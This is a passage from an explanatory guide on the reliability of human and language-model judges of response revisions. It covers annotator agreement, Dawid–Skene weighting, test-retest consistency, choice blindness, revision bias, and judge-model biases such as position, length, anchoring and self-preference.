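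Two judges can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, so a team can discard the pairs on which they disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. With this filter, the invented project would keep 80 of the curator's 112 picks. If the judges' errors are independent and each is right 79% of the time, the verdicts they agree on are right about 93% of the time. But the filter also removes difficult pairs and those that depend on taste, so the remaining examples would make the question look more settled than it is.

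### Weighting judges by reliability

A simple vote treats a careful judge and a careless one alike. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, instead estimates how reliable each judge is and what the right answers are at the same time. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied it to preference data. Each judge $j$ has a table of probabilities $C^{(j)}_{tk}$, the chance that the judge answers $k$ when the true answer is $t$. The possible answers are either response or a tie. If $\pi_t$ is the overall share of pairs whose true answer is $t$, and judge $j$ answered $y_j$ on a particular pair, then

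$$\Pr(t \mid \text{verdicts}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}.$$

The method starts with a rough guess at the error rates and uses this formula to estimate the right answers. It then compares each judge's verdicts with those estimates to get new error rates, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and prefers the revision, while two judges who are right 60% of the time prefer the baseline. Leaving out ties and starting from even odds, the odds in favour of the revision are

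$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4,$$

or an 80% chance that the revision is better. A majority vote would have chosen the baseline.

Huang and colleagues give each annotator a reliability score, the average chance of giving the answer that the method estimates to be true. An annotator who guessed evenly among the three answers would score 0.33. The average was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2. Many of the lowest scores in MultiPref belonged to annotators who had labelled very few pairs, so those scores reflect too little data more than poor judgment. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator, and the resulting scores may not describe actual people.

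When the labels were combined with equal weight, 12% of pairs were ties in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The method raised this to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. The researchers dropped the ties from training and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. For DPO on MultiPref, this raised a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most other comparisons improved, some by a lot. Automatic judges produce these win rates, so the gains don't show whether the training served people with minority tastes any worse.

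Huang and colleagues say the estimated preference isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. But an annotator who consistently prefers short responses when most others prefer long ones will get a low reliability score and lose influence. The calculation can't distinguish that annotator from one who isn't paying attention.

### Keeping the disagreement

Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve people's different views, which they consider valuable in themselves as well as useful for training models. They ask developers to publish each annotator's verdicts and to recruit annotators who reflect the population the model will serve. When a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest following courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and also publish the dissenting opinions. They acknowledge the extra cost, and that real differences are hard to separate from errors in practice.

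Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, trained without information about disagreement, favoured one response about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. This model scored 0.16 higher at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collects many ratings of each response so that researchers can compare a model's scores with the full spread of human ratings.

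Both sides are right about some disagreements. A judge's miscount of the words in the deposit email isn't worth preserving, but a vote on how firm the email should be only shows which taste is more common among the judges. The best practice is to store every verdict separately, so that a team can calculate a vote later without losing the individual verdicts.

### With only one curator

None of these methods works on the curator's verdicts alone. Kappa needs a second set of verdicts, a majority vote with one voter just repeats the curator's verdict, and with only one judge there is no disagreement to keep. Estimating the curator's reliability fails too, because curators of very different reliability could have given the same verdicts.

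Suppose the curator is equally accurate whichever response is better. The 112 wins in 180 pairs fit each of these descriptions equally well:

- The revision is better in 62% of pairs, and the curator is always right.
- The revision is better in 70% of pairs, and the curator is right 80% of the time.
- The revision is better in every pair, and the curator is right 62% of the time.

More elaborate models have the same problem. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate how good each item is along with how reliable each worker is. If responses $w$ and $l$ have quality scores $r_w$ and $r_l$, and worker $s$ has reliability $\beta_s$, the worker prefers $w$ with probability

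$$\sigma\big(\beta_s (r_w - r_l)\big).$$

A reliability of 1 describes an ideal worker, 0 a random one and −1 a worker who tends to choose the worse response. The verdicts depend only on the product of reliability and quality difference, so they don't change if reliability is halved and every quality difference doubled, or if the signs of both are reversed. A curator who systematically picks the worse response would therefore leave the same record as a good curator would if the quality differences had the opposite signs. Shejole and colleagues can at least compare many workers with one another, which isn't possible with a lone curator.

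A second judge helps, but not enough to estimate each person's accuracy. If the curator is right with probability $p_1$ and the second judge with probability $p_2$, and their errors are independent, then

$$(2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1) = 2A - 1.$$

With 66.7% agreement, the curator and the second judge may each be right 79% of the time. It could also be that the curator is always right and the second judge is right only two-thirds of the time, or the other way round. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 labels that people had already checked when it applied Dawid–Skene to two automatic labellers.

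Adding a third judge makes it possible to calculate each judge's accuracy from how often they agree. If the first and second judges agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%, then their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. This still requires that one response in each pair really is better, that each judge does better than chance, and that the judges don't share biases.

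## Whether one judge gives the same answer twice

A curator working alone has no other judge to compare verdicts with, but can judge some of the same pairs again later. *Test-retest consistency* is how often one judge gives the same verdict on a pair both times. It's the only kind of reliability that a lone curator can measure.

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared pairs of responses to their own past queries, where one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, they judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 51 (68.0%). With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%. Agreement was 73.9% for "much better" verdicts and 58.6% for "slightly better" ones, but that gap is even less certain, with an interval from −7 to 37 points.

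Even the "slightly better" verdicts were probably not pure guesses. Participants could also answer "about the same", which they did 18% of the time in the main study. If their second answers had been random, with still 18% ties, they would have matched the first only 41% of the time.

Two judges can be equally consistent for different reasons. Leaving ties aside, a judge who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time on every pair will match their own earlier verdicts 68% of the time. So will a judge who has a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Showing each pair a third time wouldn't distinguish them, because all three verdicts would match 52% of the time for both judges. Asking how strong each preference is may help more, since the random choices should mostly be reported as weak preferences.

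The difference affects how well a model could predict the judge. The researchers trained a reward model that predicted 72.8% of the "much better" verdicts, and described this as approaching the 73.9% consistency rate. But a model's accuracy can exceed that rate, because the model can always pick the judge's usual favourite, while consistency compares two verdicts that both vary. With two options and 73.9% consistency, the best possible predictor would score 74% if the judge had firm preferences on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, and 85% if the judge was equally unsure about every pair.

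The time between verdicts also affects consistency. Zhao and colleagues' art experts were more consistent, but they sometimes saw a pair again after only ten other pairs, so they may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

### Consistent and still wrong

High consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are *valid*, meaning that they measure what the team wants. A curator who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 ICML position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, gives the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". If the team meant "emotionally supportive", this annotator will give the same verdicts on every retest but measure the wrong thing.

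For the same reason, the formula that converts agreement between two judges into accuracy doesn't work for one judge's repeated verdicts. It assumes independent errors, but a person who misunderstands the task once will usually misunderstand it again. When applied to a retest, the formula gives only how often the judge picks the response they usually prefer.

Low consistency is more informative than high consistency, just as disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement. If one response in each pair really is better, a curator who reverses 20% of verdicts on a retest was wrong in at least 10% of the judgments across the two sessions.

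### Answers without a settled preference

People may change their answers because they have no opinion but want to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. Such an answer is called a *non-attitude*, an idea that goes back to a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. People may also change their answers because they form a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. This is called a *constructed preference*. A curator may choose the polite email one day because they are thinking about needing a reference from the landlord, and the firm one another day because they are thinking about the money.

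Constructed preferences can still be useful for training, unlike non-attitudes, which give a model nothing to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who would choose a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on that preference can be reasonable.

The researchers looked for both in two datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of models' responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed as a retest, so the researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a person's score changes.

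By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

These rates are hard to interpret. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The researchers also matched pairs by prompt, so the two responses could differ, and giving different scores to different responses isn't inconsistent. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In PluriHarms, more than half of the 240 inconsistent pairs came from prompts that the researchers expected people to rate differently.

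The best evidence is the 44 cases in which one person rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores in each case differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average. The researchers sorted the cases by likely cause.

| Classification | Cases | One person's scores for the same response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
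| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political claim about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, fell into the non-attitude group, as did seven of the eight with factual content. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks fell into it. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as support for their categories, but their method partly produced it, because they looked for non-attitudes where they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference. They acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking, that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently,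 and that a sample of inconsistent ratings can't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

#### Wording and harm

The PluriHarms ratings include three pairs of prompts that make what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

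Large differences were rarer for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5.0%) than for the reactor pair (24.2%). But annotators rated one reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the other on average, so many of them may have seen a real difference between the two. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the analysis covered only seven pairs.

The paper's most striking result is that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This uses another definition of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

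$$\frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for random groups of their ratings}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio. The half with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the half with higher ratios made the panel stricter.

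However, this ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their verdicts. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts on the same theme can also get a high ratio. Removing half the annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, and the paper doesn't report how many. In the appendix's simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when all five annotators came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The result does suggest that the choice of annotators affects harm verdicts, but it doesn't show that the removed verdicts were noise.

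The team also can't avoid the problem by choosing a curator with the right background. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in these ratios.

#### Objections

Carelessness could explain many of the changed ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. This is only a partial answer, because someone can pass an attention check and still click carelessly when rating a greeting.

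Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the noise, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability. The researchers answer that different causes of noise need different remedies. They would have a team discard non-attitudes, but ask clearer questions when preferences are constructed. A further objection is that errors average out over large datasets, but they reply that averaging doesn't remove a systematic effect of wording.

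They agree that full testing is expensive, but argue that a small set of repeated items is affordable. They accept that human preferences may matter less as developers train more on answers that software can check, though they expect people to keep judging what is safe or acceptable. They leave open how common these problems are and whether filtering out inconsistent verdicts would produce better reward models.

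### Defending a choice one didn't make

Under the comparison protocol, the judge gives a reason for each verdict. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how closely such reasons are tied to the choices they are supposed to explain. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset. After some choices, participants saw one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to justify the choice. On four trials per person, this was the response they had rejected. The page didn't include the other response or the A and B labels.

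Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never did. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the original 2005 experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps as they happened. In a later study of moral opinions, participants noticed between a third and a half of swaps, perhaps because they had held those opinions before the experiment.

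One of Wu's participants chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about the planet's brightness.

The justification drew on the swapped text like this in only 42 trials (21%). In 69 (34.5%), it described the response the participant had really chosen, and in 71 (35.5%), it was too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it". People who described their real choice may have been writing from memory without reading the page closely. Their failure to notice the swap doesn't mean they had no preference.

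Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who reported none at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterward. Language models classified the justifications, with some manual checking, and counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly mentioned it. The 91% is therefore the share of swaps that participants didn't report, and the share they didn't notice may be lower.

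Normal annotation involves no such trick, but files do get mixed up. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. If the invented project mislabels which response was on which side, the curator might review the "chosen" responses and find good reasons for preferring the wrong ones. The team should save the winning response's text along with its position, and collect the curator's reason while both responses are still visible.

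A retest should hide the curator's earlier verdicts. In earlier experiments that Wu reviews, people chose one face, were shown another as their choice, and accepted it. This influenced their later choices. A curator who sees "you preferred the firm email" may likewise defend that verdict instead of judging the pair again.

### Preferring a text because someone revised it

A retest also can't reveal a bias that affects both sessions equally, such as the tendency to think more highly of things described as revised. Lewis (2019), in *Department of duh*, reprints a summary of nine studies of this revision bias by Garcia-Rada, John, O'Brien and Norton.

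The first involved MBA students who had revised their resumes. The more a student had changed the resume, the more highly they rated the new version. The researchers then swapped the labels, so that originals appeared as revisions and vice versa, and showed the resumes to other people, who preferred the originals.

If $t$ is the improvement in the text and $\ell$ is the advantage of the label "revised", then the original leads by $\ell - t$ when the labels are swapped. A positive lead means that the label had a larger effect than the revising. The revising may still have improved the text, and with correct labels the revision would lead by the sum of the two effects, $\ell + t$.

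Later studies in *The Revision Bias* found a preference for revisions even when the changes were trivial, when nothing had changed, and when the revision was objectively worse. This preference came from the appeal of revisions rather than a dislike of originals. The studies also suggest that the label makes people less critical. Players of a video game described as "revised" were less sensitive to possible bugs than players of the same game without that label.

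The effect probably extends to a curator who knows which response is the revision, and may be stronger if the curator wrote it or paid someone to write it. This is an inference, since the studies dealt with things like resumes and games, not choosing training data. The closest parallel, the students' ratings of their own resumes, suggests that a curator would overrate heavy edits in particular. Such a curator could be perfectly consistent by preferring the revision every time. To check for this, the team can have the curator judge somebody else's revisions and see whether the win rate falls.

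### Standards that change during grading

A curator's standards can also shift during the work. People often don't know that they care about something until they see a response that gets it wrong. Suppose the curator in the invented project starts by checking facts and word limits. Around the 60th pair, after reading several revisions that open with a compliment to the user, the curator gets annoyed and starts marking such openings down. A revision that opens with a compliment might then lose as pair 120 even though it would have won as pair 20.

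This differs from a constructed preference that changes from one day to the next, because the curator has learned something and would stand by the new standard. The new standard may well be better, but the training data now contains verdicts made under both standards, and the record doesn't show where the change occurred. If the prompts weren't in random order, the change could also be mistaken for a difference between kinds of request.

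Fixing the criteria in advance helps, but nobody can anticipate every fault. The curator can first judge perhaps 20 practice pairs that won't count, then revise the criteria before starting on the real ones. If the curator discovers a new criterion later, they should write it down with the date and go back over the earlier pairs it affects, because otherwise similar responses would be treated differently.

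### A cheap check

The protocol's hidden repeats can measure the curator's consistency if there are enough of them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They say each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. For a project with 200 pairs, 5–8% is 10 to 16, so a small team has to repeat a larger share.

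Forty repeats would bring the total to 240 verdicts, which fit into four sessions of 60 on different days. The first session contains only new pairs, and the later ones mix in pairs from earlier days. Half of the repeats appear with the sides swapped.

Suppose the judge picks a winner both times for all 40 pairs, and picks the same response in 32 of them, or 80%. The team should report this with an interval. For small samples, the Wilson interval is more reliable than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, and here it runs from about 65% to 90%. With only 20 repeated pairs, the same 80% would have an interval from 58% to 92%.

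Because the curator prefers the revision in 62% of decisive pairs, two unrelated sets of verdicts would match about 53% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for these chance matches, is about 0.57 between the curator's first and second verdicts.

The team can learn more from the eight changed verdicts:

- If three of them are among the 20 unswapped pairs and five among the 20 swapped ones, the difference could easily be chance. If all eight are among the swapped pairs, the curator probably has a habit of picking one side.
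- If the changes go in both directions, they are probably ordinary inconsistency. If seven of the eight go from the longer response to the shorter one, the curator's standard may have shifted, though coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

The result also helps explain why the curator and the second judge agree on only 66.7% of pairs. Suppose the second judge is as consistent as the curator, and both are equally unsure about every pair. If they had the same usual favourite in every pair, they would agree 80% of the time. Agreement of 66.7% implies they share a favourite in about 78% of pairs. Just under half of their disagreements would then be on those pairs, and would come from inconsistency rather than lasting differences in judgment. If the curator's true consistency is near 65%, the low end of the interval, inconsistency could account for all of their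 disagreements.

The team can drop the eight pairs from the training data or record them as ties, but the same problem will affect pairs it didn't repeat. At 80% consistency, about 28 of the other 140 decisive verdicts would change if the curator judged them again. If there isn't time to repeat them all, the best ones to recheck are those the curator marked "slightly better".

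## Language models as judges of revisions

A curator working alone needs someone else's verdicts to find out whether other judges would agree. Many teams use a language model because it's cheap and immediately available. It can judge all 200 pairs in the invented project within minutes, without the fatigue or annoyance that a human judge might develop partway through.

The prompt for a judge model contains instructions, the user's request and the two responses under neutral labels. For the deposit email, the instructions might be:

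> Compare responses A and B to the request below. Consider whether each meets the word limit, asks for what the user wants and suits the reader. Give a short reason, then answer "A", "B" or "tie".

The judge model's prompt shouldn't reveal which response is the revision, who wrote it or what the curator thought of it. The team then sends the same pair again in the opposite order. Weng and colleagues count a response as the winner if the model prefers it in both orders, or prefers it in one and calls a tie in the other. They record a tie if the two verdicts contradict each other.

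### Order, length and added material

Swapping the order of the two responses can change the result a great deal. Suppose a judge model picks the revision in both orders for 90 of the 200 pairs, the baseline in both orders for 50, and whichever response comes first for the other 60. The revision would win 75% of the pairs if the team always put it first, but only 45% if they always put it second. Judging each pair in both orders, and counting a split verdict as a tie, gives the revision 90 wins, 50 losses and 60 ties.

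*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured 12 such biases in six judge models. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 43% of ChatGPT's verdicts and 17% of Claude 3.5's. Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, since both models changed about 9% of their verdicts when given the same prompt twice.

Newer judge models still have this problem to some degree. Weng and colleagues had four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, compare 150 pairs of responses in both orders. They counted a pair as a tie if a model's two verdicts contradicted each other, and 23% to 27% of each model's results were ties. Swapping the order therefore reversed at most about a quarter of the verdicts, and probably fewer, since some of the ties must have been real.

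Revisions often add text, and the added length can also influence a judge model. When Ye and colleagues lengthened one response without improving it, between 2% and 12% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Those pairs had a fairly clear winner, so length may matter more when a judge compares a baseline with a light revision of it. Some models favoured longer responses and others penalised them, so a team has to estimate the effect of length separately for each judge model it uses.

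A fake citation can also lead a judge model to prefer a response. ChatGPT changed 34% of its verdicts after one response gained a fake citation, compared with 9% when it judged the unchanged responses again. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15%, hardly more than the 14% it changed on a repeat. If a reviser tends to add references, somebody should check that they exist before trusting a judge model's preference for the revisions.

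### Knowing that a text is a revision

People tend to think better of things described as revised, and judge models might have learned the same bias. Ye and colleagues tested this with refined answers to 500 open-ended questions. Each judge model scored the refined answer both alone and with its history, which included the original answer.

| Judge model | Refined answer alone | With its history | Change |
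|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |

Ye and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that judge models consistently scored refined answers higher. Four scores rose, two fell by larger amounts, and the average change was almost zero. Even the increases may not come from the idea of revision, because a decent answer can look better beside a worse one.

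Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of a note saying that a text was a revision, without showing the original. In a creative-writing task that they examined closely, the note lowered GPT-4.1's average score from 5.00 to 4.80 out of 5. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 reclassified 222 messages that an older model had labelled wrongly. It got 48 right without the note and 51 with it, a negligible difference.

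There is little evidence that judge models share people's revision bias. The drop in the writing task might have occurred because the word "revision" can suggest that an earlier version failed, but this is a guess based on a single task. Hiding the label is easy, so the team should do it anyway.

### Earlier scores and verdicts

Kapetanovic and colleagues found a much larger effect when the note also included an earlier score. They had eight judge models score 20 moderately good texts on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptable. The texts stayed the same throughout. In one condition, the prompt gave an attempt number and a "prior score" below 4, which the researchers had drawn at random without regard to the text.

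Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included this note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points (95% interval 0.25 to 1.14), and the share of texts it scored as acceptable fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points. The eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear change. Across the models, the average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code reviews.

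This is called *anchoring*. People's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. In this experiment, though, the attempt number may also have contributed, because the researchers never showed the earlier score without it. They also tested only low scores, so it's unclear whether a high one would raise a judge model's score by as much.

Instructions didn't reliably fix the problem. On one summary, GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to ignore earlier scores, and by 0.63 with instructions to reason through each criterion first. The warning did help in another test, where GPT-4.1 classified 219 messages. With the ordinary prompt, including a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. The safest remedy is to leave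 the earlier result out of the prompt.

Scoring a revision in the same conversation as its baseline could therefore make the revision look worse than it is. Showing the judge model the curator's verdict could do more damage, because the model would be less likely to catch the curator's mistakes. Of the 222 messages that the older model had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 labelled 48 correctly without the older model's labels but only 25 with them.

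Claims about popular opinion have a similar effect. When Ye and colleagues added a statement that most people preferred one of the responses, Claude 3.5 changed 39% of its verdicts. If the prompt includes the curator's choice, the model's agreement is very weak evidence that the choice was right.

### Models judging their own work

Ye and colleagues also compared the scores judge models gave their own answers with the scores other models gave those answers. Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64 on average, while other models gave them 6.58. Claude 3.5 scored its own answers about half a point higher than other models did, three models scored theirs about a tenth of a point higher, and ChatGPT scored its own half a point lower.

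These differences don't all come from *self-preference*, a bias towards one's own writing. A model that gives every answer a higher score than other judges do will also score its own answers higher. ChatGPT gave the lowest scores in the refinement test too, so it may just score everything low.

Self-preference would be a particular problem if the model that wrote the revisions also judged them. According to Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, the 2024 study *Pride and Prejudice* found that models' bias towards their own output grew when they refined it in translation, reasoning and writing under constraints. The simplest precaution is to use a different model as the judge.

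Guey and Bougault tested whether a model resists good corrections to its own drafts. Many studies of self-preference use another model to decide which text is better, and that model may be biased too. Guey and Bougault avoided this by using IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word.

Their main experiment had five steps:

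1. A model wrote a response to a prompt.
2. The program confirmed that the draft broke at least one requirement.
3. The researchers generated small edits and kept one that fixed a broken requirement without breaking any others.
4. The author model accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation in which it had written the draft.
5. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation, where the text appeared only as "a draft response".

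Neither model knew that the program had approved the edit. Each made its decision three times, for 85 drafts in total.

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejected the fix | Fresh model rejected it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
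| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

Models rejected slightly fewer fixes to their own drafts (39 of 255) than fresh models did (52 of 255), whereas a bias toward their own work would have led them to reject more. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −12.9 to +2.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. In an earlier pilot with 27 drafts, both groups accepted 84.0% of the fixes.

#### What the null result leaves open

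The comparison mixes authorship with strictness, because the fresh model always came from another family. Strictness alone doesn't explain the large negative gaps for Claude and Llama, though Guey and Bougault attribute them to strict comparison models. The same four families did all the judging, and none of them rejected more than 17.5% of the fixes to its own drafts, yet fresh models rejected 43.6% of the fixes to Llama's. Models may accept edits more readily in a conversation where they wrote the draft, or the edits to Llama's drafts may have looked odd to models from other families. Only 13 of the drafts were Llama's, which is too few to tell. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other family judge each draft, which would help separate authorship from strictness.

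The main experiment also included no bad edits. A model that accepted every edit would have been right every time, so a low rejection rate doesn't show that the models could recognise good edits. A curator needs a judge model that also rejects edits that make a response worse.

Another gap is that the program checks only the listed requirements. One author sensibly rejected an edit that added a required name to a limerick, because the edit broke the rhyme scheme. Guey and Bougault had GPT-4o-mini classify the authors' reasons, and it labelled 38 of the 39 rejections as objections to a flaw and one as a preference for the original. They didn't classify the fresh models' reasons, so we can't tell whether authors are unusual in this respect. A stated reason may also differ from the actual cause of the rejection.

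The study covers only small edits by mid-tier models. The researchers avoided stronger models because they make too few mistakes on IFEval. Self-preference may be more likely where quality is a matter of taste, such as how firm an email should be. The result doesn't contradict *Pride and Prejudice*, because a model that accepts a correction to its draft may still overrate its own refinements.

### How often people and judge models agree

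Weng and colleagues also gave their 150 pairs to three non-experts, who didn't know which response was which. Each pair had one response from a small model before reinforcement learning and one from the same model afterwards. The table shows the majority verdicts.

| | Trained model better | Tie | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four judge models | 95 | 35 | 20 |
| Majority of three people | 76 | 61 | 13 |

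The judge models and the people reached the same overall conclusion. Excluding ties, the judge models preferred the trained model in 83% of pairs, and the people preferred it in 85%. The main difference was that the people called many more ties. Ties also had different meanings, because a person had to choose "tie", while a judge model could produce one by contradicting itself when the order of the responses changed.

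The models and people could have reached matching totals while disagreeing about many of the individual pairs. The totals in the table would be the same whether the two majorities agreed on 124 of the 150 pairs (83%) or on only 21 (14%). Unrelated verdicts with these totals would agree about 43% of the time. The check is good evidence that the trained model was better overall, but it doesn't show whether a judge model could decide which individual revisions to keep. The researchers describe it as a small diagnostic check.

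Agreement also depends on which people a team asks. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), trained internal annotators and outside annotators from the general public judged the same 209 pairs and gave the same verdict 70% of the time. GPT-4 then judged 85 pairs, and its verdicts matched the trained annotators' in 64% of cases and the outside annotators' in 44%.

Yan and colleagues present the 64% as a drop from the 70% agreement between the human groups, but the figures aren't comparable. They chose the 85 pairs with a focus on cases where the human groups had disagreed, so those pairs were probably harder than average. The result does suggest that GPT-4's judgments tended to match those of the trained annotators when people disagreed. That may be because the trained annotators were more accurate, or because GPT-4's judgments reflected similar preferences. If similar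 preferences are the reason, a judge model might also disagree with a curator who has unusual tastes.

### Using a revision to score a response

A judge model often does better when it can compare a response with a good answer, called a *reference*. However, many requests have several good answers, and a response can lose points just for differing from the reference. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having a model improve the response according to the request and the criteria. The judge model then scores the original response, using the improved version as the reference. A good response needs few changes, so it stays close to its reference.

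To compare two responses, the method picks one at random and revises it, using the other as guidance. The judge model then compares both original responses with the revised one. The researchers tested this with GPT-4 on three sets of human preferences.

| Reference given to GPT-4 | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4's own answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
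| Revised response | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% | 78.1% |

The revised reference raised average accuracy by about 3 points over no reference. Using GPT-4's own answer as the reference lowered accuracy on AlpacaFarm. The revised reference avoided that drop, although it did slightly worse than GPT-4's answer on LLMBar. In a separate test on stories, revised references slightly improved the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's scores, while human-written references weakened it.

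The method assumes that the revision is good enough to serve as a standard. That makes it circular when the team wants to know whether the revision is better than the baseline. Let $s(y, r)$ measure how similar a response $y$ is to a reference $r$, with 1 as the highest possible value. If the revised response $y'$ is also the reference, then

$$s(y', y') = 1 \geq s(y, y')$$

for every baseline $y$. The revision can't lose, even if it contains a mistake that the baseline avoided. A judge model that reads both texts has more freedom than a similarity formula, but would still be comparing the baseline with a text that the prompt presents as the standard. With the revised deposit email as the reference, the baseline would look incomplete for not setting a deadline, though the user never asked for one.

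Making a new revision of one of the two emails would weaken this bias but might not remove it. If the same model wrote the original revision and the reference, both may add deadlines, and the judge model would score the revision higher for matching. The team could safely use a reference that doesn't depend on the revision, such as a checked list of facts or the user's word limit.

### Whether a judge model can replace a person

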